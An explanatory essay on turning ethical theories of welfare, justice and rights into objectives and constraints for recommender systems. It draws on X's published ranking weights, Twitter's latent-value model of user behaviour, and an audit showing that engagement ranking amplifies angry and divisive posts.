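# How ethical theories can set the objectives of recommender and ranking systems

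## What a ranking system optimises and what an ethical theory must supply

A recommender system is software that chooses items for a person from a larger set and puts them in order. The items can be posts, news stories, products, songs, jobs or other people. Most large systems compute a score for each item and sort by it, so a social media feed, a shop's front page and a list of suggested contacts are all rankings.

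Computer scientists have become very good at increasing a chosen score, but engineering alone can't settle what the score should measure. It could be the chance of a click, whether the reader is glad afterwards, or whether small publishers get a fair share of readers. Philosophers have long argued about related questions, such as what makes a life go well, how to share out benefits, and what nobody may do to one person for the sake of others. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have turned some of their answers into formulas, targets and limits for ranking systems. An ethical idea can change a feed only if it is put in a form that a ranking system can use, so this section first describes how these systems work.

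### From candidates to a sorted feed

According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X (Twitter until 2023) is the only major social network that publishes parts of its ranking code, so its "For You" feed is a convenient example.

When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidates. As X (2026) describes the process, some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others are posts by strangers, which a model finds by comparing a numerical summary of the user's history with similar summaries of posts. Filters throw out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from an account the user has blocked or muted. A neural network then reads the user's past activity and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, mute its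 author, report it, and so on through a list of fifteen actions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score(u, p) = Σₐ wₐ · P(user u takes action a on post p)

Last, the system sorts the candidates by score and shows those at the top. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the code as of August 2026, reports that the system keeps 50 of a few thousand candidates after scoring and shows 35 of them.

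A ranking system's objective is the quantity that engineers build it to maximise. Here the objective is a weighted sum of predicted engagement, where engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. People choose the weights applied to the probabilities that the neural network predicts.

Twitter first published its weights in 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that no major platform had done so before. He also noted that the weights were not in the released code, because engineers adjust them so often that the company kept them in a separate file. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists revised weights from that year: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a click through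 to a profile and 13.5 for a reply. The reply weight had already changed by then, as Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, had read it in the first days as 27 times the weight of a retweet.

Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts even when the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same. In an invented example, the model gives post A a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and post B a 6% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. If only these two actions count, under the revised 2023 weights A scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.235 and B scores 0.5 × 0.06 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.30, so B ranks first. In the August 2026 code, a like still has a weight of 0.5, but a reply has a weight of 5. A then scores 0.15 and B scores 0.13, so A ranks first.

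X released a rewritten version of its code in January 2026, but researchers criticised it as little help to anyone trying to understand the feed. The documentation of May 2026 gave the formula without the weights. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported that the August release included them. Some parts remain private, including the systems that use X's language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The weights also keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who follows every release, reads the weight on "not interested" as having gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December.

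The weights in X's ranking formula don't directly show how much X values each action. X sets them partly to correct for frequency, since a rare action needs a large multiplier to have much effect on the total. Each weight therefore mixes a judgement about how much an action matters with a correction for how seldom it happens, and an outsider can't easily separate the two. The weights also apply to predictions about a single viewer. When the August code gave a report a weight of −234, people were soon repeating that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this is wrong because the weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will report the post, and the formula doesn't count reports that other people have filed.

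The same system also has a constraint, a condition that every ranking must meet even if meeting it lowers the objective. If the viewer has blocked the author, the post never appears, whatever its score would have been. A high predicted chance that the viewer will block the author only lowers the post's score, and a high enough chance of a reply can make up for it. Much of the disagreement between ethical theories, once someone tries to program them, is about which concerns to include in the sum and which to treat as constraints.

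### Exposure, and why a ranking may involve chance

A feed also distributes something among the people whose items it ranks. Creators, meaning the people or organisations behind the items, want others to see their work, and a place near the top is worth far more to them than a place near the bottom. To put a number on this, researchers give each rank k an attention weight vₖ, which stands for the chance that a user looks that far down. A common choice is vₖ = 1/log₂(1 + k), which comes to 1 for the top place, about 0.63 for the next and 0.5 for the one after that. The exposure of item j is then the attention it can expect from its positions, summed over users:

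E(j) = Σᵢ Σₖ vₖ · Pᵢ(j, k)

Here Pᵢ(j, k) is the probability that the system places item j at rank k for user i. In an ordinary sorted feed, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1. The attention weights assume that people read a list from the top, so they fit less well where an app shows one full-screen video at a time.

The formula allows probabilities between 0 and 1 because a strict sort can turn a small difference in predicted quality into a large difference in exposure. If a model rates two articles at 0.201 and 0.200 for each of a million readers, a strict sort always puts the same article first, and the other gets 37% less exposure because of a half-percent difference in predicted quality. If the system instead tosses a fair coin for each reader to decide the order, each article has an expected exposure of about 0.815 per reader.

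Randomising the order also makes optimisation easier. Exposure varies smoothly with the probability that each post appears in each position, so a standard optimisation method can search for the best probabilities. Searching every possible ordering is infeasible even for 35 posts. Garrett Birkhoff proved that any table of these probabilities is a mixture of ordinary orderings, provided that the probabilities for each post and for each position sum to one. The system can therefore draw one of those orderings at each visit. The drawback is that a fairness condition written this way holds only on average, and a reader may get a slightly worse order on a given day.

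X spreads exposure to some extent by simpler means. After computing the weighted sum, its August code could lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. It also reduced the scores of repeated posts by the same author, so that the second kept 62.5% of its score and later ones kept at least 25%. X's engineers added both rules, which do not follow from the viewer's predicted engagement alone.

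### Three families of theory

Ethical theories bear on rankings in roughly three ways, depending on whether they start from welfare, from justice or from rights.

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, and philosophers disagree about what it consists of. Hedonists say it consists of pleasant experience minus unpleasant experience, so they would assess an hour of scrolling by how it felt. Preference theorists say a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. This leaves open whether to infer what people want from their behaviour (revealed preference) or to ask them (stated preference). Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship or health, are good for people whether or not they want them. In 2009, Rodriguez and Watkins proposed a "eudaimonic" recommender, which would aim at lives of deep engagement with the world.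 In *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi say they think this proposal is unfeasible in practice because nobody has settled what a good human life is.

Besides an account of welfare, an ethical theory needs a rule for cases where one person's gain is another's loss. The utilitarian rule is to make the total of everyone's welfare as large as possible. This rule is simple to write down, but it requires a common scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss, and it does not depend on how the total is distributed among people.

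Theorists of justice object to that blindness but disagree on the remedy. Suppose three policies would leave two people with welfare levels of 12 and 2, 7 and 5, or 4 and 4. The totals are 14, 12 and 8, so a utilitarian picks 12 and 2. Maximin, the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, selects 7 and 5. Someone who cares only about equality has to prefer 4 and 4, even though both people would be better off with 7 and 5, which critics raise as the levelling-down objection. Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, so if enough means 4, both 7 and 5 and 4 and 4 are acceptable to them. Prioritarians add up welfare as utilitarians do but give a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is (mathematically, they sum a concave function of welfare). Whether they choose 12 and 2 or 7 and 5 depends on how much more weight they give. Someone who believes in desert couldn't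 choose from these figures alone, because they don't show what each person did to earn their share. In ranking, desert usually takes the form of merit-based exposure, which gives items attention in proportion to their quality or relevance.

A right limits what others may do to its holder, even for the sake of a larger total benefit. If people have a right to keep their medical history private, then a recommender that infers a pregnancy from shopping habits and displays it to the household wrongs the shopper, and better recommendations for a million other customers do not by themselves justify this. Some rights are written into law, but a moral right does not depend on a statute. Milano and colleagues describe rights as "qualitative constraints on actions", in contrast to utility, which analysts can quantify. They sort the ethical problems of recommenders by whether the system lowers someone's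 utility or violates a right, and by whether it does so immediately or only creates a risk. An inaccurate suggestion is an immediate loss of utility. Lax security that could leak sensitive data puts a right at risk, and on their view exposing someone to that risk can be a wrong even if no leak happens.

The simplest arrangement would put welfare in the objective and rights in the constraints, with justice in either, but programmers can arrange them differently. For example, they can enter a right as a very large penalty in the weighted sum. In most tests the result will look like a prohibition, but a large enough benefit elsewhere will outweigh the penalty.

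### Four choices in every specification

A specification is an ethical principle turned into an explicit formula, target or constraint. Whoever writes one has to decide whose interests count, what to measure, how to combine the measurements, and what to rule out. Ethical theories often cover one or two of these decisions and leave the rest to the programmer. X's feed reflects a decision on all four, although nobody derived those decisions from a theory.

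**Whose interests count.** X's weighted sum contains only the viewer's predicted actions. Separate rules, such as the slot for little-seen posts, account for authors' interests. The 2023 code also served the company's own interest by multiplying the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The sum has no term for a person whom a post defames but who never sees it. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, name four groups that any recommendation affects: the users who receive it, the providers whose items compete for attention, the platform, and society, which bears side effects such as the spread of false claims about vaccines.

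Platforms do not observe welfare, merit or respect for a person. They record clicks and viewing times, and with some effort they can collect survey answers, exposure figures or ratings by outside judges. Every specification therefore replaces what the theory is about with a proxy that a computer can record. Much of the evidence on whether a specification works is about how far the proxy differs from what it replaces.

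A ranking system must choose **how to combine** values both within one person's score and across people. X sorts each viewer's feed separately. Because one viewer's order takes nothing away from another's, sorting every feed by score also maximises the total score across all viewers. This gives the feed the form of a utilitarian sum, with predicted engagement in place of welfare, without anyone having argued for one. If the objective also includes creators' interests, the feeds can no longer be optimised separately, because an item's exposure adds up across all users.

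A rule can also implicitly give people unequal weight. Milano and colleagues cite Spotify's royalties, which the company pooled and divided among artists by number of streams. Suppose two subscribers pay 10 each, and one plays a star 90 times while the other plays a small band 10 times. The band receives 2. If each subscriber's fee went only to the artists that subscriber played, the band would receive 10. Under the pooled rule, the heavier listener has nine times as much influence over how the money is divided.

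Filters determine what X's feed rules out. They remove posts by blocked authors, posts containing muted words, and posts that the company classes as spam or gore. Once a designer adds constraints, somebody has to decide what happens when no ranking satisfies all of them, or when the only rankings that do are nearly empty.

### The economics already inside recommender design

Of these theories, recommender research started out favouring preference satisfaction. Milano and colleagues describe its traditional task as finding good items, meaning items that match the user's preferences, and its usual tests score a system on how well it predicts what people will pick. Their main finding is that designers of multi-stakeholder recommenders, which take several groups' interests into account at once, have kept this outlook and extended it to more parties. These designers use the methods of neoclassical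 welfare economics. They treat people as rational choosers, equate a person's welfare with the satisfaction of their preferences, and infer those preferences from choices. A team that follows this approach has in effect taken a position on what to measure, even if it has never discussed ethics.

Milano and colleagues use a consequentialist framework, judging systems by their outcomes, but say that they do so for practical reasons and don't endorse it. Engineers most often build in this kind of evaluation, probably because it is easier to implement. The article therefore sets aside the rights half of its own classification.

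They then take up a series of objections, some of which concern who is in the model. A family may share one Netflix account, in which case the taste that the system infers from it belongs to no one in the household. There is also no natural limit to who counts as affected, since recommending a song can shift the popularity of a genre and, in time, a broader fashion. They reply that a recommender built only around its users has the same problem with shared accounts. They concede more on the second objection, since utilitarians who try to count every consequence of every act have never solved this problem either. The practical course, they say, is to draw a boundary, justify it and leave it open to challenge.

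Comparing different parties' interests is harder. A listener's enjoyment, a musician's income and a platform's store of data have no common unit, yet a system that trades them off must use one. Milano and colleagues answer that designers who claim to serve only the user make the same trade-offs without making them visible. For example, online shops commonly rank less popular products above ones their own model rates as more relevant, because slow-moving stock is a problem for the shop. A multi-stakeholder objective at least lets others see and dispute that interest. This is a good argument for openness, but it doesn't provide a common unit.

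The deepest objections are about preferences. People choose on bad information and against their own aims. Someone who keeps picking sugary snacks may also care about their health, but a recommender that learns from the picks will offer more snacks. Economists call such preferences "dirty", and some propose to work from "laundered" ones, meaning what the person would want if they had the facts right. To find these, an analyst would need to see the same person choose under several framings and know a good deal about what that person knows. A recommender rarely has either kind of information. Steering people towards the choices an expert thinks they would make can also be criticised as paternalistic.

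Milano and colleagues accept most of this, but reply that any way of presenting options influences choice and that large platforms need some way to narrow the options. They recommend audits, continuous monitoring of the preferences a system picks up, and explanations that let users steer it. Those measures would help to catch a system that models its users badly. They would help less with the feedback loop that Milano and colleagues also describe, in which recommendations change what people want and the system then satisfies the wants it helped to create. If people now sincerely hold the new preferences, the preference account implies that satisfying those preferences is good for them, however the preferences arose. A critic who says that a user was better off with last year's feed needs a standard of welfare that does not change with the feed, which revealed preference can't provide.

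## Welfare inferred from behaviour: Twitter's model of user value

Behaviour can be evidence of what is good for people even if their good doesn't consist in it. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) used this idea in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* to model what Twitter's users value. (Belli worked at Twitter, Milli was an intern there and Hardt was a paid consultant.) People reply to posts because they are angry, click to find out what a post is about, and watch videos out of temptation, so the total number of these actions doesn't measure what people value. Each action is still some evidence of value, and a retweet is probably better evidence than a click. Engineers usually pick a weight for each action, but Milli and colleagues wanted to estimate from data how strong the evidence is.

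The Twitter study's method comes from measurement theory, which psychologists and political scientists use for things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology. A researcher names the thing to measure (the "construct"), states how it relates to things people can observe, and then looks for evidence that the resulting number tracks it. Jacobs and Wallach brought this language into computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). In the Twitter study, the construct is the value of a recommendation to the person who receives it.

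### A hidden variable and an anchor

Milli and colleagues represent value by a latent variable, meaning one that never appears in the data. It is called V, and it equals 1 if the user values the post and 0 if not, with nothing in between. The objective is the probability of value given everything the user did:

P(V = 1 | all of the user's behaviours)

A recommender can learn to predict this number for posts the user hasn't seen, just as it would predict a like. The designers have to choose a Bayesian network and an anchor instead of a weight for each action.

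A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly depend on which others. The study's network covers Twitter's push notifications, such as a message that several accounts have just liked somebody's post. A user had to open a notification from the phone's home screen or click on it in the app's notifications tab before they could retweet the post, reply to it or follow its link, so arrows run from "open" and "click" to those later actions. Arrows also run from V to every action except looking at the notifications tab, which people do for many other reasons.

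Nobody records V, so data on clicks and replies can't by themselves show how either relates to it. The designers therefore choose an anchor, one recorded action whose relation to value they state in advance. Twitter's users could press "See less often" on a notification, and Milli and colleagues assumed that nobody presses it on a post they value, so P(V = 1 | See less often) = 0. They decided against the favourite button as a positive anchor because people also favourite posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

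The method needs three assumptions about the anchor:

- **Sensitivity to value.** Whatever else the user has done, the chance of a press must differ between valued and unvalued posts.
- **No effects on other actions.** No arrow may run from the anchor to another behaviour, which is plausible for a button that people usually press last.
- **Equal meaning.** Once a user has pressed the button, the actions that led up to the press must add no further information about value. A press after a click has to be as conclusive as a press without one.

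These assumptions are enough because they let the analyst work out how often any pattern of behaviour, such as clicking and then replying, occurs with a valued post and how often with an unvalued one. The data show how often the pattern occurs with a press of the button and how often without. If the analyst knows the press rates for valued and unvalued posts, this gives two linear equations in the two unknown frequencies. Sensitivity guarantees a unique solution, because if the press rates were equal, the equations would carry the same information. The other two assumptions let the analyst work out the press rates, provided the analyst also knows the overall share of posts that users value and the rates at which valued and unvalued posts draw the actions that lead up to a press.

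### A worked example

Suppose that users value half of all posts, never press the button on a post they value, and press it on 1% of posts overall. They must then press it on 2% of the posts they don't value. If the chance of a press depends only on value, the share of unvalued posts among those with some behaviour b is

P(V = 0 | b) = P(press | b) / P(press | V = 0)

If users press the button on 1.2% of the posts they click, then 1.2/2 = 60% of those posts are unvalued, and a click implies a 40% probability of value. If they press it on 0.2% of the posts they retweet, then 10% of those posts are unvalued, and a retweet implies a 90% probability of value.

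The figure for clicks is odd because it implies that a clicked post is less likely to be valued than a post picked at random. Milli and colleagues got a similar result from an early version of their network. They found that users were more likely to press "See less often" after clicking or opening a notification, probably because they wanted to see the post before judging it. Clicked posts therefore get more of these presses for a reason unrelated to their value. They fixed this by adding arrows from "click" and "open" to the anchor.

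With those arrows, the model requires the rates at which users click on valued and unvalued posts. Milli and colleagues estimated these rates by comparing notifications Twitter sent at random with notifications its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones.

Suppose users click on 4% of random notifications and 6% of algorithmic ones. They then click on 4% of unvalued posts, and must click on 8% of valued posts to bring the average to 6%. A third of clicked posts are therefore unvalued, so a click now implies a 67% probability of value. Users press the button on 1.2% of clicked posts, so they must press it on 3.6% of the unvalued ones among them. If users can retweet only after clicking, the share of unvalued posts among retweeted ones is 0.2/3.6, or about 6%, and a retweet implies a 94% probability of value.

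### What the model learned

Milli and colleagues fitted their model to three days of data on how millions of users responded to these notifications. The table gives the probability that a user who took the action on the left values the post.

| Action | Actions independent given value | No arrows from click and open to the anchor | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Open | 0 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
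| Watch video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Follow link | 0 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favourite | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweet | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Quote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The full model ranks retweets above replies and replies above clicks. In the simplest model, Milli and colleagues raised negative estimates, such as −1.194 for a click, to zero. Probabilities can't be negative, so these estimates show that the simplest model's independence assumptions are false. The full model produced only one negative estimate, −0.072 for users who turned off notifications altogether.

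The model also accounts for combinations of behaviours. If a user opens a notification from the home screen and then stays active in the app for a long time, the model estimates a 0.906 probability of value. The estimate is only 0.641 when the same activity follows a click in the notifications tab, presumably because that user was already in the app for some other reason. A plain weighted sum can't capture this difference because it adds the same amount for the activity in both cases.

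### Judging a measure of value without engagement

A rise in clicks can't show that the model measures value if value and engagement differ. Milli and colleagues report no engagement figures and instead use the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook that sorts evidence for the validity of a measure into five kinds. They present results for one kind, internal structure, meaning whether the parts of a measure relate to each other as theory predicts. As they expected, every action in the full model except turning off notifications raises the probability of value above the starting 0.5, and a favourite counts for more than a click.

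This is weaker evidence than it looks. The designers had rejected the earlier network because it failed the same expectations, and plausible answers are to be expected from a model that was revised until it gave them. There was a good independent reason for the revision, since people do look before they judge, but an ordering that guided how the model was built can't also be used to test it.

The other kinds of evidence would come from outside the model. Researchers could examine whether the recorded actions cover enough of what "value" means, and interview users about why they press each button. They could check the estimates against surveys, as Milli later did for Twitter's timeline, and check that the estimates don't vary with the race or sex of a post's author. They could also deploy the objective and see whether more people complain or leave. Milli and colleagues describe these checks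 but report no results from them and no live test of the objective.

Validity is also separate from reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, links validity to systematic error and reliability to random error, which makes results vary when the same procedure is repeated. A measure can give consistent results that are wrong, and a single fit to three days of data doesn't show whether Twitter's measure is consistent.

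### What the anchor assumes about welfare

The model is a preference account of welfare that combines stated and revealed preferences. Pressing "See less often" comes close to stating what the user wants, and the user's other behaviour is interpreted by how often it occurs together with that press. "Value" therefore means roughly that the user did not want to see less of that kind of post, which can be true even if seeing it did not make them better off.

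Angry replies were one of the reasons for distrusting engagement, yet the model gives replies a probability of 0.932. It treats users who reply in anger but never press the button the same as users who enjoyed the post. Quoting gets exactly 1.0 in every version, even though people often quote a post to attack it. The method produces that value if nobody in the data both quoted a post and pressed the button.

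Temptation raises a similar problem. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a user as having an impulsive system and a reflective one. When a post appeals to the impulsive system, the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to leave. The reflective system decides only when the impulse is absent. If pressing "See less often" also takes reflection, the posts best at keeping people scrolling will get few presses because users don't stop to reflect, and Twitter's model will overrate those posts.

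Few people use buttons such as "See less often". Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Staff from most of the platforms said that only a few percent of their users use any ranking control other than "follow". If the people who reply most never press "See less often", replies will look like strong evidence of value whether or not those people were glad to see the posts. Some users also press negative buttons to hurt an account they dislike.

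Still, the workshop's findings give some support to the choice of anchor. Cunningham and colleagues found that negative controls often correlate highly with ratings of quality and with survey answers. When Facebook added simple negative feedback, such as clicking the X on a post, to a model it used in ranking, its "worth your time" survey measure rose by 3.3%. Clicking "See less often" is probably a reliable sign that a post is bad, but it is much less clear that a retweet without that click is a sign that a post is good.

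### What the prior and the random notifications can get wrong

Before fitting the model, Milli and colleagues set the overall share of valued posts (the "prior") to one half. They say the choice doesn't matter much because it only rescales the results. This is right for sorting one person's feed. In the simple version of the worked example, where the anchor depends only on value, lowering the prior to 20% reduces the probability of value from 40% to 4% for a clicked post and from 90% to 84% for a retweeted post, so the retweeted post still comes first.

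The prior matters more when a system does something other than sort. Notifications interrupt people, so a designer might send one only if the user is more likely than not to value it. In the same example, the clicked post passes this test with a prior of 80%, which gives a 76% probability that the user values it, but fails with a prior of 50%. The prior would also affect the result if the designer added another term to the objective, such as creators' interest in exposure, because the prior changes the size of the differences in value relative to that term.

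The comparison between random and algorithmic notifications is a greater weakness. Once clicks and opens point to the anchor, the probability of value after a click or an open no longer depends on the anchor. As in the worked example, it depends on the prior and on how much more often people click on notifications the algorithm chose than on random ones. If users in fact valued 20% of the random notifications, the probability of value after a click would be 78% instead of 67%.

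The algorithm may also have raised clicks without raising value. Suppose it had learned to favour posts with teasing first lines, and this alone raised clicks from 4% to 6%. The method would attribute the extra clicks to value and still produce 67%. Milli and colleagues give this warning themselves, calling their approach heuristic and saying it needs care. Cunningham and colleagues list Twitter among the platforms that had switched their feeds to ranking by predicted engagement, so the problem could well have affected its notifications too. In that case, the evidence about what users value would partly reflect past optimisation for engagement.

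### Why a probability of value is not an amount of welfare

Even a perfect estimate of P(V = 1) would not measure how much a post matters to the reader. V is either 0 or 1, so a post with a 90% chance of making a reader smile ranks above one with a 60% chance of helping the same reader find a job.

Another difficulty arises when a decision affects several people. Suppose a ranking update raises the probability of value from 0.5 to 0.6 for one user, on posts about job openings, and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8 for each of two others, on jokes. The sum of the probabilities falls by 0.1, so an engineer who maximises that sum will reject the update. A utilitarian would first ask whether the job openings matter more than twice as much to the first user as the jokes do to each of the others.

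The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes the comparisons that different welfare functions need. Maximin requires comparisons of levels, such as whether one person's welfare is at least as high as another's. A utilitarian sum requires comparisons of units, such as whether one person's gain is three times another's loss. A zero comparison shows only whether someone is above or below a line that means the same for everybody. A yes-or-no variable can provide at most such a line. Adding up its probabilities gives the expected number of times that somebody values something. This resembles approval voting, where voters mark as many options as they like and the option with the most marks wins. It may be a reasonable way to choose, but it doesn't add up welfare as utilitarianism requires.

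Many economists have thought that no data could supply a unit for comparing different people's utility. Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932 that "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." William Stanley Jevons had earlier argued that if one mind were a thousand times more sensitive than another in every respect, both people would make the same choices and nobody could discover the difference. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, accepts that evidence alone can't settle such comparisons, even if it includes facial expressions and brain activity, but argues that people can still make them by adopting a fixed link between something observable and utility. Linguistic conventions similarly settle what a foreign word means when the speaker's behaviour fits several translations.

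An anchor is a link of this kind. Milli and colleagues assume that pressing the button means V = 0 for every user. This puts everyone who presses it on the same side of a common threshold, but doesn't show how far from the threshold each person is.

Philosophers and economists have proposed common units, but each proposal needs a further assumption. One is to give everybody 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this treats a person content with cheap food and a person satisfied only by caviar as equally well off when each gets their favourite, which may be unfair to the modest eater. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends the economist Francis Edgeworth's proposal to use the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive as the unit, but a log of clicks doesn't record those increases.

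### What became of the approach

X still ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, explain why such sums remain common even though latent-value models exist. Employees can understand and adjust the weights, and employees may be better than current models at anticipating how publishers will try to game the system.

That study keeps the weighted sum and uses a simplified anchor to choose the weights. It counts each "love" reaction on Facebook as one unit of utility, and values the other reactions by how closely they correlate with "love" across links that people shared. This is the kind of assumption that List describes, and this time it supplies a unit. It also counts people who often react with "love" for more than people who rarely react. Milli and colleagues call the choice illustrative and suggest that a platform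 could use surveys instead.

They prove that, in their model, the best weight for users is proportional to how faithfully a reaction indicates value, divided by the variance of the platform's predictions of it. If one reaction is twice as faithful as another but its predictions have four times the variance, it should get half the weight. They tested this by re-ranking links that people had shared on Facebook in 2017. The top links under their weights had more user value than those under Facebook's own weights, which gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. They also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites. The gain in user value depends on the study's own definition of value, so the results for misinformation and quality, which the weights did not target, are stronger evidence for the method.

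In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) deployed a latent-variable model on YouTube Shorts. They don't build on the Twitter study, but they share its premise that behaviours are noisy measurements of something hidden. Instead of the Twitter model's single yes-or-no variable, theirs has three continuous ones, for how much a person consumes, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. The ranking score leaves out the second, on the grounds that a tendency to respond isn't evidence of liking. This deals with part of the angry-reply problem, since a strong reaction no longer counts in a video's favour unless other signs suggest it was positive. In a 14-day experiment, the model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%, although the paper doesn't define that measure. Chang and colleagues also ran a kind of reliability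 check that the Twitter study lacks. They trained the model three times from scratch, and the three variables kept the same roles.

Their model also corrects for how readily each user gives feedback, the length of the video and the context of the session. If one viewer likes twice as many videos as another, the correction attributes much of the difference to a habit of giving feedback, though the viewer may be enjoying the videos twice as much. Jevons's argument implies that behaviour can't show which explanation is true, so the correction includes a judgement about how to compare viewers, even though its purpose is to make predictions less biased.

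In both designs, engineers decide what the hidden variable should stand for. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) criticises most attempts to go beyond engagement on these grounds, and argues that a system should infer each user's own motivations because the right values differ from person to person. Other engineers have gone back to asking users directly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) argues that an absolute level of satisfaction is hard to define from behavioural signals, even when they come from several sources. The system it describes therefore asks viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and trains on their answers, which are extremely sparse.

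## Welfare as stated preference: the audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm

Asking users what they want is useful only if their answers differ from what their behaviour already suggests. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, by auditing Twitter's feed from outside the company. They preregistered the audit, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

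### Two feeds for the same person

In February 2023 the team recruited 806 American adults through a crowd-working site. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, while an overlay hid the tweets. At the same time the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. Some took part several times, so the data contain 1,730 pairs of feeds.

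Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but that could be because people choose to follow emotional accounts. Comparing two feeds for the same person controls for that choice, but it doesn't show whether people prefer the angriest posts from the accounts they follow and have no way to ask for more of them. Milli and colleagues therefore asked users about each tweet, including whether they "want to be shown tweets like" it when they use Twitter. They scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

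The tweets in Twitter's ranked feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed. On a scale where 0 means the author is not at all angry and 1 means slightly angry, participants rated the chronological tweets 0.35 on average and the ranked ones 0.55. Milli and colleagues report this difference as 0.47 standard deviations, based on how much participants' averages varied in the chronological feed. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. The share of tweets with out-group animosity, meaning hostility in a left-leaning tweet towards people on the right or the reverse, rose from 8.5% to 11.6%, an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. The ranked tweets also made participants feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

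Readers of the ranked tweets reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The team had expected them to be happier and less angry, since platforms test their algorithms for whether people come back.

On the direct question, the ranked tweets scored only slightly higher than the chronological ones (0.53 against 0.51, an effect of 0.06). For political tweets, the ranked ones scored lower (0.47 against 0.52, an effect of −0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one, so the two kinds of evidence differ on how much good the algorithm was doing. They differ only in degree, however, because participants said "yes" more often than "no" even for the political tweets that Twitter's ranking selected.

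The participants were younger than Twitter's American users in a 2020 election survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%). Nearly a third of the sessions that people agreed to start yielded no usable data. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. As for lasting harm, Milli and colleagues point out that experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

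### Reranking by the answers

In an exploratory analysis, the team simulated a feed based on the answers. They pooled the roughly twenty tweets in each person's two feeds and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. In a second version, they subtracted half a point from the score of any tweet with out-group animosity. The table gives the effects of all three rankings relative to the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

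| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | Ranking by answers | Answers, with hostile tweets marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political | −0.18 | +0.79 | +0.81 |

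The large gains in the last two rows are expected, because the ranking used answers participants had already given. A working recommender would have to predict those answers for posts the user hasn't seen, and its predictions would have some error.

Part of the fall in anger also comes from the makeup of the pool, not from participants' preferences. Half of the pool came from the chronological feed, so ten tweets drawn at random from the whole pool would have an anger effect of roughly 0.24, about half that of Twitter's ranking. Participants' choices account only for the further drop to 0.11, so their effect is real but smaller than the comparison with Twitter's ranking suggests.

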